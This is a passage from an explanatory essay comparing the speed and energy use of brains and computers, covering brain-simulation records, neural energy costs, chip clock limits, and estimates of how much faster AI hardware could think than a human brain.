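Processors can all update neurons during the millisecond time step and have to wait only for the exchange of spikes, so Végh's argument about the time step is mistaken. His formula also sets the limit at the number of steps in the run. Oddly, this means that simulating three hours instead of ten seconds raises the limit about a thousandfold, although the computer does the same work in each step. Dividing the total work by the number of stages that must run in sequence gives a much higher limit. For 10^11 neurons, 10,000 steps contain 10^15 neuron updates, so if each step is one such stage, the greatest possible speedup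 is 10^11. Végh remarks that the large amount of work each processor does within a step may hide his limit, but in that case the limit doesn't restrict the number of neurons.

The remaining communication delay limits a simulation's speed more than its size. Végh puts the round trip for a signal in a stadium-sized supercomputer at about a microsecond, a thousandth of the 1-millisecond time step. He also worries that one processor must contact all the others in turn, which would take 10 milliseconds for 10 million processors at one per nanosecond. But each processor can pass the message on, so the number that have it doubles every round, and 24 rounds are enough. Végh accepts that grouping processors reduces the delay. If the exchange took 100 microseconds, a simulation could run at most ten times faster than real time, but the simulated network could still grow, because a larger network gives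 the processors more work between exchanges. The exchange may take longer as the network grows, so there is probably some limit on its size, but not the one Végh calculated.

### The 80,000-neuron model

Végh's figure of a few tens of thousands of neurons comes from an experiment in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network Simulation Software NEST* (van Albada and colleagues, 2018). SpiNNaker is a machine with up to a million simple processor cores, built to simulate networks of neurons. NEST is a program that simulates them on ordinary computers. Van Albada and colleagues used both to run the same model of a small patch of cortex, with about 80,000 neurons and 0.3 billion synapses.

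The experiment simulated a model of 80,000 neurons, and Végh misreads that size as the point where scaling "stalled". Van Albada and colleagues called the model the largest yet run on SpiNNaker and said that it prepared the way for circuits "of arbitrary size". They reasoned that neurons in a larger model would need only moderately more synapses each, because about half of each neuron's synapses already came from within the patch.

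Végh also blamed context switching for SpiNNaker's low speed. He estimated that a core with 1,000 neurons would spend about 30 million clock cycles per time step on switching between them, ten times as many as a 3-gigahertz processor has in a millisecond. This assumes that each neuron is a separate task, but a program can update the neurons one after another in a simple loop. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, a later study of the same model, gives figures that test the estimate. Each core had 80 neurons and 400,000 cycles per step. At Végh's rate of 30,000 cycles per neuron, switching alone would have taken 2.4 million cycles, so the machine can't have been working as he supposed. Each core had 80 neurons because the machine's tables for routing spikes could not handle fewer per core.

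Originally, however, SpiNNaker took 20 seconds to simulate one second of activity in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and NEST took three. The later study describes SpiNNaker running the model in real time, with the same number of neurons but the work divided up differently. The 20-fold slowdown was therefore not inherent to the model or the machine.

Végh had better reason to expect brain simulation to resemble HPCG rather than HPL, because simulation moves a lot of data for each operation. But he attributes HPCG's low scores mainly to the serial work of coordinating processors. Even a single chip, which doesn't have to coordinate with others, scores far below its peak on HPCG because its memory can't supply numbers fast enough. Adding chips increases memory bandwidth but doesn't shorten serial work.

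In 2019 he estimated that even a machine with a billion processors would score below 10^16 FLOP/s on the HPCG benchmark. By June 2026, according to TOP500, four much smaller machines had scored between 1.4 and 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so his estimate of the serial fraction was evidently too high.

### Simulations the size of a brain

Supercomputers had run networks far larger than Végh's limit before he proposed it. In 2012 IBM used Sequoia to simulate about 530 billion very simple neurons with 137 trillion synapses, more than the 10^14 in the example above. In 2013 a Japanese and German team used NEST on the K computer, Fugaku's predecessor, to simulate 1.73 billion neurons.

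Wenlian Lu and colleagues (2024) simulated a network of 86 billion neurons, about as many as in a human brain, on 14,012 accelerators. They used brain scans to estimate how strongly different regions connect. In 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle ran a model of an entire mouse cortex on Fugaku. The model had only about 9 million neurons, but each was a branching cell made up of many electrically connected pieces.

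| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Sequoia, about 1.6 million cores | About 26 minutes |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | About 40 minutes |
| Cortical patch, 2018 | 80,000 | 0.3 billion | SpiNNaker; NEST on a cluster | 20 seconds; 3 seconds |
| Lu and colleagues, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 accelerators | Roughly 1 to 2 minutes |
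| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | About 32 seconds |

Végh was wrong about how many neurons a computer could simulate, though none of the four largest runs reached real time. The table also shows that computing time depends heavily on how each neuron is modelled. Lu and colleagues simulated nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as the mouse team, but took only about two to four times as long for each simulated second. Lu's team modelled each neuron as a single point that adds up inputs and fires at a threshold, with no dendrites to calculate.

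*Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models* estimates how many neurons a single computer could simulate in real time if memory bandwidth were its only limit. The answer is about 16,000 for a simple model, 790 for an intermediate one and 1.7 for a detailed reconstruction of real cells. Even with the simple model, 10^11 neurons would need about 6 million such computers. The study notes that better algorithms could overcome this limit, and accelerators have much faster memory. But the computer could simulate nearly 10,000 times as many neurons with the simplest model as with the most detailed one, and that ratio is as large as many of the uncertainties in estimates of the brain's computing power.

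The run by Lu and colleagues also shows that a TEPS score can be far from the speed of a simulation. Their neurons fired at average rates of about 7 to 30 Hz in different tests. Multiplying these rates by the 47.8 trillion synapses and dividing by the computing time gives roughly 5 to 12 trillion synaptic events per second. NVIDIA's score of 410 trillion TEPS came from fewer but newer chips. When the firing rate rose fourfold, the computing time less than doubled, so much of that time apparently went on work that doesn't depend on the number of spikes, such as updating neurons and synchronizing the processors.

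Slowness matters most for learning. At one to two minutes per simulated second, a day of brain activity would take two to four months to simulate, and more than six years at the K computer's speed. Végh quotes van Albada and colleagues' warning that this put studies of learning and development beyond the reach of the supercomputers of the time. Energy is another obstacle, since each synaptic event in their experiment used about 5.8 microjoules on either system. At 10^14 events per second, a brain-sized network would draw 580 megawatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts. Earlier SpiNNaker tests had used as little as 20 nanojoules per event, which would still come to 2 megawatts.

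None of these simulations has been shown to think. IBM's network used simplified neurons and synapses to test a chip design, and the company said it was not a biologically realistic model of the human brain. The K computer simulation was a test of the software, and its neurons were connected at random. Lu and colleagues' network had about half as many synapses as the usual low estimate for a brain, with wiring inferred from scans that can't show individual connections. It reproduced patterns of blood flow recorded in a resting person and some of the brain's responses in a visual task. The mouse model had far more realistic cells, but covered only the cortex and left out the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning. A faster computer would not supply missing biological detail or correct the wrong connections, and it isn't known how much each contributes to the simulations' inability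 to think.

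## Why is the brain slow and parallel?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and this small supply may be the main reason its signals are slow. Fast nerve cells use more energy and take up more room than slow ones, and an animal has to find the food to run them. If so, slow signalling is a way to save energy, and parallelism lets the brain do a lot despite it. But the slowness could also be a limitation imposed by the brain's materials, which are salty water, fat and protein rather than copper or silicon.

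### What speed costs in nerve tissue

A neuron's voltage can change only as fast as charge crosses its membrane. If twice as many channels were open, the cell would respond in about half the time, but ions would also leak through twice as fast, and the pumps that push them back would use twice as much energy. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, attributed 28% of the cortex's energy use to keeping neurons at their resting voltage. Making neurons respond ten times faster would therefore raise the cortex's energy use to about 3.5 times its present level, before counting the stronger synaptic currents they would need.

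Frequent firing uses even more energy. Lennie estimated that one spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. About half of this goes to currents in the receiving cells and a third to carrying the spike along the axon. If cortical neurons averaged 100 spikes per second, the cortex would use 79 times as much energy as it does, or roughly 700 watts.

The main drawback of faster signalling along an axon is the space it takes up. In a bare fibre, speed rises only with the square root of thickness, so doubling the speed takes a fibre four times as thick, with 16 times the volume. Vertebrates avoid much of this extra bulk by wrapping axons in myelin, a fatty insulation with gaps that the spike jumps between. *Myelin Plasticity and Repair* notes that myelin allows speeds that would otherwise require giant axons. A squid's giant axon, about half a millimetre thick, conducts at roughly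 25 metres per second, and an insulated fibre a hundredth as thick can match it.

Even in insulated fibres, speed rises in proportion to thickness, according to *Myelinated axon physiology and regulation of neural circuit function*, so doubling the speed takes four times the volume. White matter, which contains most of these fibres, already makes up about half of the human brain. If everything in it doubled in thickness, the brain would grow to 2.5 times its present volume. Distances inside the brain would grow by more than a third, so travel times would fall by only about a third instead of a half.

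Myelin also needs upkeep. *Axonal energy metabolism, and the effects in aging and neurodegenerative diseases* reports that spikes in insulated fibres use less than 1% of white matter's energy. *Current Insights Into Oligodendrocyte Metabolism* attributes about 82% of white matter's energy use to maintenance by glia, the supporting cells, some of which make the myelin. This maintenance requires energy whether or not any spikes pass.

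Some evidence suggests that evolution has limited the use of thick axons. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* cites a survey of 16 nerve tracts in five species, in which differences in conduction speed could not explain the differences in thickness. The rate at which a fibre carries information explained them better. Axons seem to work at the lowest acceptable rate because spare capacity uses a lot of resources.

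### Communication and computation in the cortex

The cortex may use most of its signalling energy to send signals over long distances. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimated that computation takes about 0.1 watts and long-distance communication about 3.5 watts. Much of the 20 watts usually quoted for the whole brain goes to regions outside the cortex, to upkeep, and to heat lost when cells turn glucose into ATP.

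*Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021), a physicist's commentary on Levy and Calvert's study, distinguishes communication from computation. Communication carries information from one place to another without changing it, as the optic nerve does. Computation transforms inputs into a new output. For Levy and Calvert, this means a neuron estimating something from the signals it receives.

The ratio of 35 is less certain than it looks. An earlier draft, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put it at just over 20. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) had attributed 99.998% of a neuron's energy use to communication, whereas a ratio of 35 implies 97%. By Lennie's figures, currents in the receiving cells account for 52% of the energy used by a spike, so counting all of those currents as computation would make computation use more energy than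 communication.

Chips also use far more energy to move data than to compute with it. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule), while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 65,000 times as much.

Lennie assumed that a spike reaches 17,500 synapses and that half of them transmit it. His figures imply about 20 femtojoules per successful transmission, or about 180 including a share of the energy used at rest and for upkeep. Roughly, then, a brain can deliver a signal and apply a stored synapse strength with one to ten times the energy a chip uses for the addition alone, and thousands of times less than the chip uses to fetch a stored value. The brain saves much of this energy by keeping the stored value where the signal arrives.

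### Why clock speeds levelled off

Chip designers face their own version of the trade-off between speed and energy. A chip's wires and transistors hold electric charge, and each switch from 0 to 1 and back moves some charge from the power supply to ground. The power this takes is:

Switching power = a × C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance (how much charge the circuit holds per volt), V the voltage, f the clock frequency and a the share of the circuit that switches in a typical cycle. A higher clock frequency usually requires a higher voltage, because transistors switch faster at higher voltages. If voltage must rise in proportion to frequency, power rises with the cube of frequency.

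For about three decades, shrinking transistors hid this problem. Each generation of transistors was about 30% narrower, so twice as many fitted in the same area. Capacitance and voltage both fell by about 30%, and the clock could run about 40% faster. The power per transistor was then 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, so twice as many transistors produced about the same heat.

In the mid-2000s voltage stopped falling fast enough, because a transistor that switches at a lower voltage also leaks more current when it is off. Leakage rises about tenfold for each drop of a tenth of a volt or less. With the voltage fixed, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1.4, or about 1, times the heat per transistor, so doubling the number of transistors doubles the heat. Intel's fastest desktop chips reached their cooling limits at nearly 4 gigahertz, well short of the 10 to 20 that journalists had predicted.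 Its Core 2 processors of 2006 performed as well at little more than half that speed. Some later processors passed 5 gigahertz, but AMD's MI355X, which has thousands of arithmetic units, peaks at 2.4.

Adding parallel units was a better use of the power. Suppose a designer replaces one processor with two, each running at 80% of the original frequency and voltage. Together they use about 1.02 times the original power (2 × 0.8 × 0.8²) and do 1.6 times as much work, if the work can be divided between them.

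This advantage depends on lowering the voltage. At a fixed voltage, a slower clock reduces the power but not the energy per operation, which even rises slightly because current leaks for longer during each operation. A neuron works at about a tenth of a volt, compared with nearly a volt in a chip, which helps explain its low energy use. But low voltage can't fully explain the neuron's slowness. Jacob Cannell calculated in *Brain Efficiency* that electronic switches at the brain's voltage could still run at megahertz speeds, about a thousand times faster than a neuron's peak firing rate.

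### A wide, slow memory

Cannell explains the remaining slowness by arguing that a small power budget is better used for memory than for speed. If reading a stored value takes a fixed amount of energy, the power supply limits the number of reads per second. A designer must then choose between a large memory read slowly and a small one read quickly.

Reading 10^14 one-byte synapses every millisecond takes a bandwidth of 10^17 bytes per second. With the same bandwidth, a one-gigahertz machine that read all its memory every clock cycle could have only 100 megabytes, a millionth as much as the synapses hold.

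Cannell argues that the large memory is more powerful because a learning system needs room for what it has learned. He estimates that a person takes in about 10^15 bits in a lifetime, even after nearly lossless compression, and that 2 × 10^14 synapses at 5 bits each can store the same amount. He thinks this match is probably not a coincidence. Both numbers are very rough, though, and people clearly don't keep a nearly lossless recording of their lives.

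His energy calculation is more convincing. Moving 10^15 bits of synapse strengths across the three centimetres between a graphics chip and its memory would take about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A brain leaves the synapse strengths where they are and moves only the neurons' signals, which are about 10,000 times fewer.

Cannell also calculated how much power a machine as efficient as the brain would need to run faster. He assumed 10 watts for a brain running at one kilohertz. At the same energy per operation, the machine would need 10 kilowatts at one megahertz and 10 megawatts at one gigahertz. He notes that at one megahertz, a brain-sized machine would give off about as much heat per square centimetre of surface as a current graphics chip. Engineers know how to cool a surface like that, so by his figures, heat would not rule out a machine a thousand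 times faster than the brain.

### How close is the brain to physical limits?

The trade-off between memory and speed requires only that each read uses some energy. Cannell makes the stronger claim that the brain's energy use is within about a factor of ten of what physics allows for a machine of its size. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel called the claims in Cannell's essay radical, and the contest rewarded people for examining them.

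In one of his main arguments, Cannell treats a wire or axon as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which must use a minimum amount of energy to pass on a bit. For roughly a billion metres of wiring at 10 bits per second, this minimum comes to about one watt. Levy and Calvert's figure of 3.5 watts for communication is less than four times that.

Critics questioned whether physics sets any such minimum per nanometre. Erasing a bit always uses some energy, but moving one doesn't require erasing anything, and a signal's charge can spread along a wire instead of passing from one segment to the next. Light carries signals through kilometres of glass with little loss. Cannell agrees that light is far more efficient over long distances, but points out that its wavelength makes optical parts too large for the dense short connections in a brain or a chip. That's a good practical objection,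 but it means his minimum applies only to a particular kind of wiring.

Commenters also doubted that a cell could be near a limit when it pumps many thousands of ions to register one spike. Cannell replies that precision requires many particles, because random variation matters less as their number grows. He calculates that an 8-bit multiplication needs about 100,000 charge carriers. But each additional bit of precision takes about four times as many, so a 5-bit synapse would need only about a sixty-fourth of that number. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but thinks the most precise ones account for most of the energy used.

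Levy and Calvert found that a neuron's computation yields 10^8 times fewer bits per joule than the ideal. This seems to contradict Cannell, but he uses a different baseline. Levy and Calvert compare a neuron's energy use with the minimum for the information it produces, while Cannell takes the brain's wiring and precision as given and asks how little energy any machine could use to run them. He also concedes that the brain may be 10 to 100 times wider than it has to be, and a smaller brain would have shorter wires.

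Cannell may therefore be right that a machine with a brain's wiring, size and precision could not use vastly less energy than a brain. But he hasn't shown that intelligence requires that wiring or precision.

### Power per cubic centimetre

A commenter using the name Max H draws nearly the opposite conclusion from energy use. Chips give off far more power per unit of volume than brains, and chip designers usually use more power by raising the clock speed. He infers that once engineers can run the brain's methods in silicon, they will be able to run them much faster than the brain does.

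In 2024 he took a processor that gives off 100 watts per square centimetre and assumed it was one millimetre thick, which works out to 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre. For the brain he used 10 watts in 1,000 cubic centimetres, or 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. The processor's power density is therefore 100,000 times the brain's, although he later gave the ratio as about 10,000. With the more usual figures of 20 watts and 1,200 cubic centimetres for the brain, the ratio is 60,000.

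The weakest part of this comparison is the thickness assumed for the chip. Nearly all the heat comes from a layer of transistors and wires perhaps a hundredth of a millimetre deep, and counting only that layer would raise the ratio a hundredfold. But the chip also needs memory, a power supply and cooling to run, and including their volume would lower the ratio. NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server with eight accelerators, draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and takes up about 154 litres.

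| What one counts | Watts per cubic centimetre | Compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Active layer of a chip, 0.01 mm thick | 100,000 | 6 million times |
| Slice of a chip, 1 mm thick | 1,000 | 60,000 times |
| Whole server (10.2 kW, 154 litres) | 0.066 | 4 times |
| Brain (20 W, 1.2 litres) | 0.017 | 1 |
| Whole human body (100 W, 70 litres) | 0.0014 | 0.09 times |

The server's advantage over the brain is only a factor of four. The brain relies on the heart, lungs and skin for fuel and cooling, so it may be fairer to compare a whole server with the whole body, which makes the ratio about 46. Either way, most of the factor of 60,000 came from leaving out the equipment around the chip.

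Power density doesn't measure computing either. A three-kilowatt, 1.7-litre electric kettle has about a hundred times the power density of a brain. A chip can use more power because it does more operations or because each operation takes more energy. The 348 MI355X accelerators needed to hold one byte per synapse would draw nearly 500 kilowatts at their rated 1,400 watts each, or about 24,000 times as much as a brain, even if the network ran no faster than real time.

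Max H's point about power still holds, whatever the volume. Engineers can supply a machine with kilowatts or megawatts, while an animal can't supply its brain with even a few hundred watts. By Cannell's figures, a machine as efficient as a brain could run a thousand times faster than a brain on 10 kilowatts, about the power of that one server. Nobody has built a machine that efficient, and its memory, wiring and switches would all have to be fast enough too.

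### What a faster brain would cost

If the energy per operation is fixed, thinking faster doesn't increase the energy a thought uses. A 10-watt machine that solves a problem in 1,000 seconds uses 10,000 joules, as does a 10-kilowatt machine that solves it in one second. But an animal would gain little from thinking quickly and then resting, because its brain uses most of its energy even at rest. Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025) describes a review that found demanding tasks raise the brain's energy use by only about 5%. An animal also needs its memories and senses available all the time, which favours many slow parts over a few fast ones that switch between tasks.

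Slow signalling therefore seems to save resources for an animal that has to build its brain from cells. But it is a disadvantage compared with what other materials allow. Signals in metal wires travel more than a million times faster than in the fastest nerve fibres, and by Cannell's own estimates need not use much more energy per bit over the same distance.

We can't work out how much computing a brain does from either explanation. For a given energy per synaptic event, 20 watts supports the same number of events per second whether many synapses work slowly or a few work quickly. The energy supply sets an upper limit only if we know the least energy an operation can take, which Cannell and his critics disagree about. If the true minimum is far below Cannell's estimate, the limit is too high to be very informative, and the brain could be well below it.

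Neurons are slow because of what they are made of and how little energy they have. Neither limit applies to a machine connected to the electricity grid, so we have no reason to treat the brain's pace as a natural speed limit for thought. How much faster a machine could run depends on how much energy it uses per operation, where today's chips are much worse than brains, and on how quickly it can move data.

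## Do faster clocks mean faster thinking?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom put the peak speed of a neuron at about 200 Hz and that of a processor at about 2 GHz, a difference of seven orders of magnitude. He added that nerve fibres carry signals at no more than 120 metres per second, while processors can communicate optically at the speed of light. People often take figures like these to mean that a computer with human abilities would think millions of times faster than a person.

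Bostrom argued more narrowly that slow neurons force the brain to work in parallel and prevent it from quickly finishing any computation with many successive steps. A mind that added fast serial processing to the brain's methods could therefore do many tasks more efficiently. Elsewhere in the book, he imagined an emulation, a detailed software copy of a brain, running 10,000 times faster than the original. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He chose that speed as an illustration and didn't derive it from clock speeds.

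### The 10,000-fold claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did derive it from switching speeds, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They assumed that an unusually fast neuron fires 100 times a second and that the work of one spike might take 1,000 transistor operations. With a transistor that switches a billion times a second, the calculation is:

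10^9 switches per second ÷ (100 spikes per second × 1,000 successive switches per spike) = 10,000

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online note to the book, they explain that the figure of 1,000 counts consecutive switches. They allow hundreds of transistors to represent one neuron's state, and suppose that all of them must change 1,000 times in succession for each spike. They consider this generous, and offer the result as a lower bound on what physics permits, not a prediction of what it takes to simulate a neuron in detail. The estimate also leaves out the computation that decides whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if that needed a chain of well over 1,000 switches in purpose-built circuitry.

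The calculation uses the 10 milliseconds between spikes where it needs the shorter time in which a neuron can respond to its inputs. Changing the length of a neural step, and the number of switches needed to imitate it, gives these speed advantages:

| Successive switches per neural step | Neural step of 10 ms | 5 ms | 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
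| 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 1 million | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The figure of 10,000 could easily be ten times too high, but the machine keeps some advantage unless each step takes about a million switches in a row. The assumed switching speed is also a low estimate, because a signal usually passes through ten or more logic gates in one clock cycle. A run of 1,000 switches may therefore take well under 1,000 cycles.

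Critics attacked the passage online soon after the book came out. One objected that a neuron does far more computing per spike than the figure allows. At 1 FLOP per synaptic event, a neuron that has 1,000 synapses and fires once a second needs 1,000 FLOP per spike, and each FLOP takes many transistor operations. The critic wouldn't rule out billions of transistor operations per spike.

That may be right about the total work, but the speed depends on how many operations must run one after another. Beniaguev's network needs about 10 million pairs of operations to imitate one neuron for a millisecond, but nearly all of them can run in parallel. If each of its seven layers adds up its inputs in pairs, the longest chain has about 100 operations. At four clock cycles per operation, a one-gigahertz circuit would finish the chain in 0.4 microseconds, 2,500 times faster than the neuron, not counting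 the time to move data. The circuit would be very expensive because it would need millions of multipliers for every neuron.

Another critic, arguing that a real chip would be slow, overestimated the work needed to simulate 7,000 interconnected neurons. He modelled them as a multiplication of two tables, each with 7,000 rows and 7,000 columns. That takes about 700 billion operations, which an H100 accelerator completes in roughly a millisecond, or a million cycles. But the neurons' current activity is a single list of 7,000 numbers, and multiplying one table by one list takes 49 million multiplications, 7,000 times fewer. Reading the table from the H100's memory, at two bytes per number, takes about 29 microseconds. Even the critic's millisecond is a tenth of the 10 milliseconds he allowed the neurons.

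One participant who had first called the argument false withdrew his objection after Max H defended the argument with his point about power density, but others did not withdraw theirs. After someone pointed out that the figure of 1,000 referred to steps in a row, a critic agreed that an AI on a large cluster might have a much higher serial speed than any person, but he doubted that this would be enough to outwit human society.

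Part of that dispute came from the phrase "modern hardware". Yudkowsky and Soares meant today's transistors, arranged in whatever way suits the task. Many readers took it to mean the accelerators companies can buy today, which arrange those transistors very differently.

### Fifty tokens per second

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil (2024) worked out how fast such accelerators can run a language model, using NVIDIA's A100 as his example. Its clock runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second, but the chip can do hardly anything useful in one cycle. Reading a number from the nearest shared memory takes about 30 cycles, and reading one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. With other delays, such as starting a program on the chip, even the smallest multiplication of two tables of numbers takes about 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,300 cycles.

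A multiplication that small leaves most of the chip idle. To get close to the advertised peak rate, the tables have to be large enough to keep the chip busy for about 100 microseconds. A typical large language model then had about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that had to follow one another. The time for one token, the piece of text a model produces in one step, was therefore:

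200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

At 20 milliseconds per token, each user can receive 50 tokens per second, which Erdil considered not far from human reading speed. The chip can serve many users during those 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't speed up any one user's text.

Erdil's figures show that the limit was partly a matter of price. An operator willing to waste most of the chip's capacity could use multiplications that take 4.5 microseconds each. At 200 multiplications per token, each token would take 0.9 milliseconds, which is about 1,100 tokens per second. A real model's tables may be too large for such short multiplications, unless the operator spreads them over many chips and keeps the communication between chips short.

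He also calculated that a brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s, has enough computing power to run the models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, so he saw no meaningful sense in which those models thought faster than people. This compares throughput, the total number of tokens per second across all texts. A chain of 200 neurons at 5 milliseconds each takes one second, so a brain that spent one neural step on each multiplication could write only one token per second in any one text. It would reach the higher rates only by writing thousands of texts at once. By this rough measure, an A100 running at full efficiency was already 50 times faster per step.

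### Token speeds since 2024

The chipmaker Cerebras was offering models at much higher speeds within months of Erdil writing that his calculation explained why nobody did. Willison (2024) reported in *Cerebras Inference* speeds of 1,800 tokens per second for a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 450 for one with 70 billion. In his own test, the smaller model replied at 1,833 tokens per second.

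Much of the gain comes from memory bandwidth. To produce a token, a chip has to read all the parameters that the model uses for it. An MI355X reads 8 terabytes per second, so it needs about 9 milliseconds to read 70 billion parameters of one byte each. This limits one chip to 114 tokens per second on a single text, however fast its arithmetic is. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate with 44 gigabytes of memory beside the arithmetic units. At the bandwidth the company gives for its CS-3 system, the chip can read all of it in 2 microseconds.

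In May 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model (Cerebras, 2026). This was 6.7 times faster than the next-fastest service, which ran on GPUs, and 23 times faster than the median provider. In August OpenAI introduced a service that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the speed of its standard service (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). The standard service therefore runs at roughly 54 tokens per second, close to Erdil's figure from two and a half years earlier.

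The highest figures come from the makers of the hardware. Cerebras (2026) claims over 4,400 tokens per second for its new CS-4 system. The startup Taalas claims over 17,000 for a chip with one 8-billion-parameter model built into its circuits. Hardware from the chip designer Groq runs that model at about 600, according to *Taalas HC1*, an article by a contractor for Taalas. Hart (2026), in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*, gives up to 3,431 for newer Groq hardware on a 31-billion-parameter model, but that figure still needs independent confirmation.

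| Hardware | Model and parameters | Tokens per second in one text | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, early 2024 | Typical large model | 50 | Erdil's calculation |
| Cerebras, August 2024 | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 450 | Willison, from the maker |
| Cerebras, May 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | 981 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, size undisclosed | Up to 750 | OpenAI |
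| Cerebras CS-4, August 2026 | GPT-OSS-120B, 117 billion | Over 4,400 | Cerebras |
| Taalas HC1, 2026 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Over 17,000 | Taalas |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a model is to run. Kimi K2.6 uses only a small part of its trillion parameters for any one token, and GPT-OSS-120B uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion. Cerebras also speeds up Kimi with speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. When the guesses are right, the model produces several tokens with the latency of one, so predictable text needs fewer sequential steps than its length suggests.

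Distance between chips isn't yet the main obstacle. Kimi's parameters take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each, so storing them requires at least 12 of the wafer-sized chips. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to pass from one CS-3 to the next, or 60 microseconds for a full circuit of 12. At 981 tokens per second, each token takes about 1,020 microseconds, so passing signals between chips takes up about 6% of the time.

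When a model writes faster, the time it takes to finish a task falls by a smaller factor. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) describes tests by Cerebras on GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks, in which the fast service wrote 14 times faster than the standard one but finished only 5.6 times faster. A plausible reason is that other steps, such as running programs and waiting for files, took as long as before. If so, by Amdahl's formula, those steps made up about 11.5% of the original time, and even an infinitely fast model would finish only 8.7 times faster.

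### A circuit for every connection

An engineer who works on AI accelerators replied to Erdil that these chips are slow because they share their arithmetic units among all of a model's connections. A machine could instead copy the brain by giving each connection its own multiplier, so that parameters never had to move. The engineer estimated that an H100 has about 564,000 multipliers, so a model with 175 billion parameters would need as much silicon as about 310,000 H100s, or twice that on a stricter reading of the chip's specifications. Assuming that the machine ran at about the H100's clock speed and the brain at one or two kilohertz, the engineer estimated that the machine would be one to two million times faster.

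Erdil answered that a brain-scale machine would be too large to run on such a fast clock. With 10^15 multipliers, it would need about 2 billion times the area of an H100, or 2 square kilometres. Light takes more than 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a clock synchronising the whole machine could tick only about 300,000 times a second. He added that a network's later layers must wait for the earlier ones, so one tick could never complete a full pass through the network.

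The engineer replied that large machines don't need a single clock. Thousands of chips could each keep their own time and exchange results over optical links, with a cluster of chips for each layer. In his example with 187 layers, a million-fold speedup leaves 1.6 nanoseconds per layer. He assumed only about a metre of cable in total, which is too little for a machine of this size. One layer would occupy about 10,000 square metres, and light needs a third of a microsecond to cross a square that large, 200 times the time available per layer. The 187 layers would then take about 60 microseconds, which is about 3,000 times faster than the 187 milliseconds a brain would take at one step per millisecond.

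So Erdil was right that distance rules out the million-fold figure for a flat machine. But his own limit of 300 kilohertz is still 300 times the 1 kilohertz that the engineer attributed to the brain. Erdil also acknowledged that stacking the silicon would help. If each layer were a millimetre thick, 2 square kilometres of silicon would fit in a cube less than 13 metres wide, which light crosses in 42 nanoseconds.

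Power is a harder problem than distance. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so nearly 2 billion of them would draw more than a terawatt, about a third of the world's average electricity generation. Slower clocks, or circuits that stayed idle until a spike arrived, could greatly reduce the power needed. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build the full machine, because shared hardware earns more for the same silicon and electricity.

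Taalas has since built something like it on a small scale. *Hardwired*, an article written shortly after the company introduced its chip, describes how the chip stores a parameter and multiplies by it in the same place, so it doesn't need to fetch anything from outside memory. The whole 8-billion-parameter model fits on 815 square millimetres. At 17,000 tokens per second, each token takes 59 microseconds, or about 1.8 microseconds for each of the model's 32 layers. A neuron takes 1 to 5 milliseconds to respond. If the company's figures hold up, the chip therefore gets through successive layers roughly 500 to 3,000 times faster than a brain gets through successive neurons. The article notes that nobody had yet published independent tests.

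That is far less than a million, even though the chip has no memory traffic to slow it down. At one gigahertz, 1.8 microseconds is 1,800 clock cycles, whereas the engineer had allowed ten per layer. The speed gain also required compromises. *Taalas HC1* reports that storing the parameters in only 3 to 6 bits clearly harmed the model's quality. The chip can run only the model built into it, apart from small adjustments. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the same limitation for their simplest hard-wired brain, which could not learn.

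### Neurons a thousand times faster than life

BrainScaleS, a family of chips from Heidelberg University, is closer to a speeded-up brain than any language model is. Its neurons are small analogue circuits, and each one's voltage rises, leaks away and triggers a pulse according to equations like those for a real cell. How quickly the voltage changes depends on how much charge the circuit stores and how easily current flows. The stored charge on a chip is tiny, so changes that take milliseconds in a cell take microseconds in the circuit.

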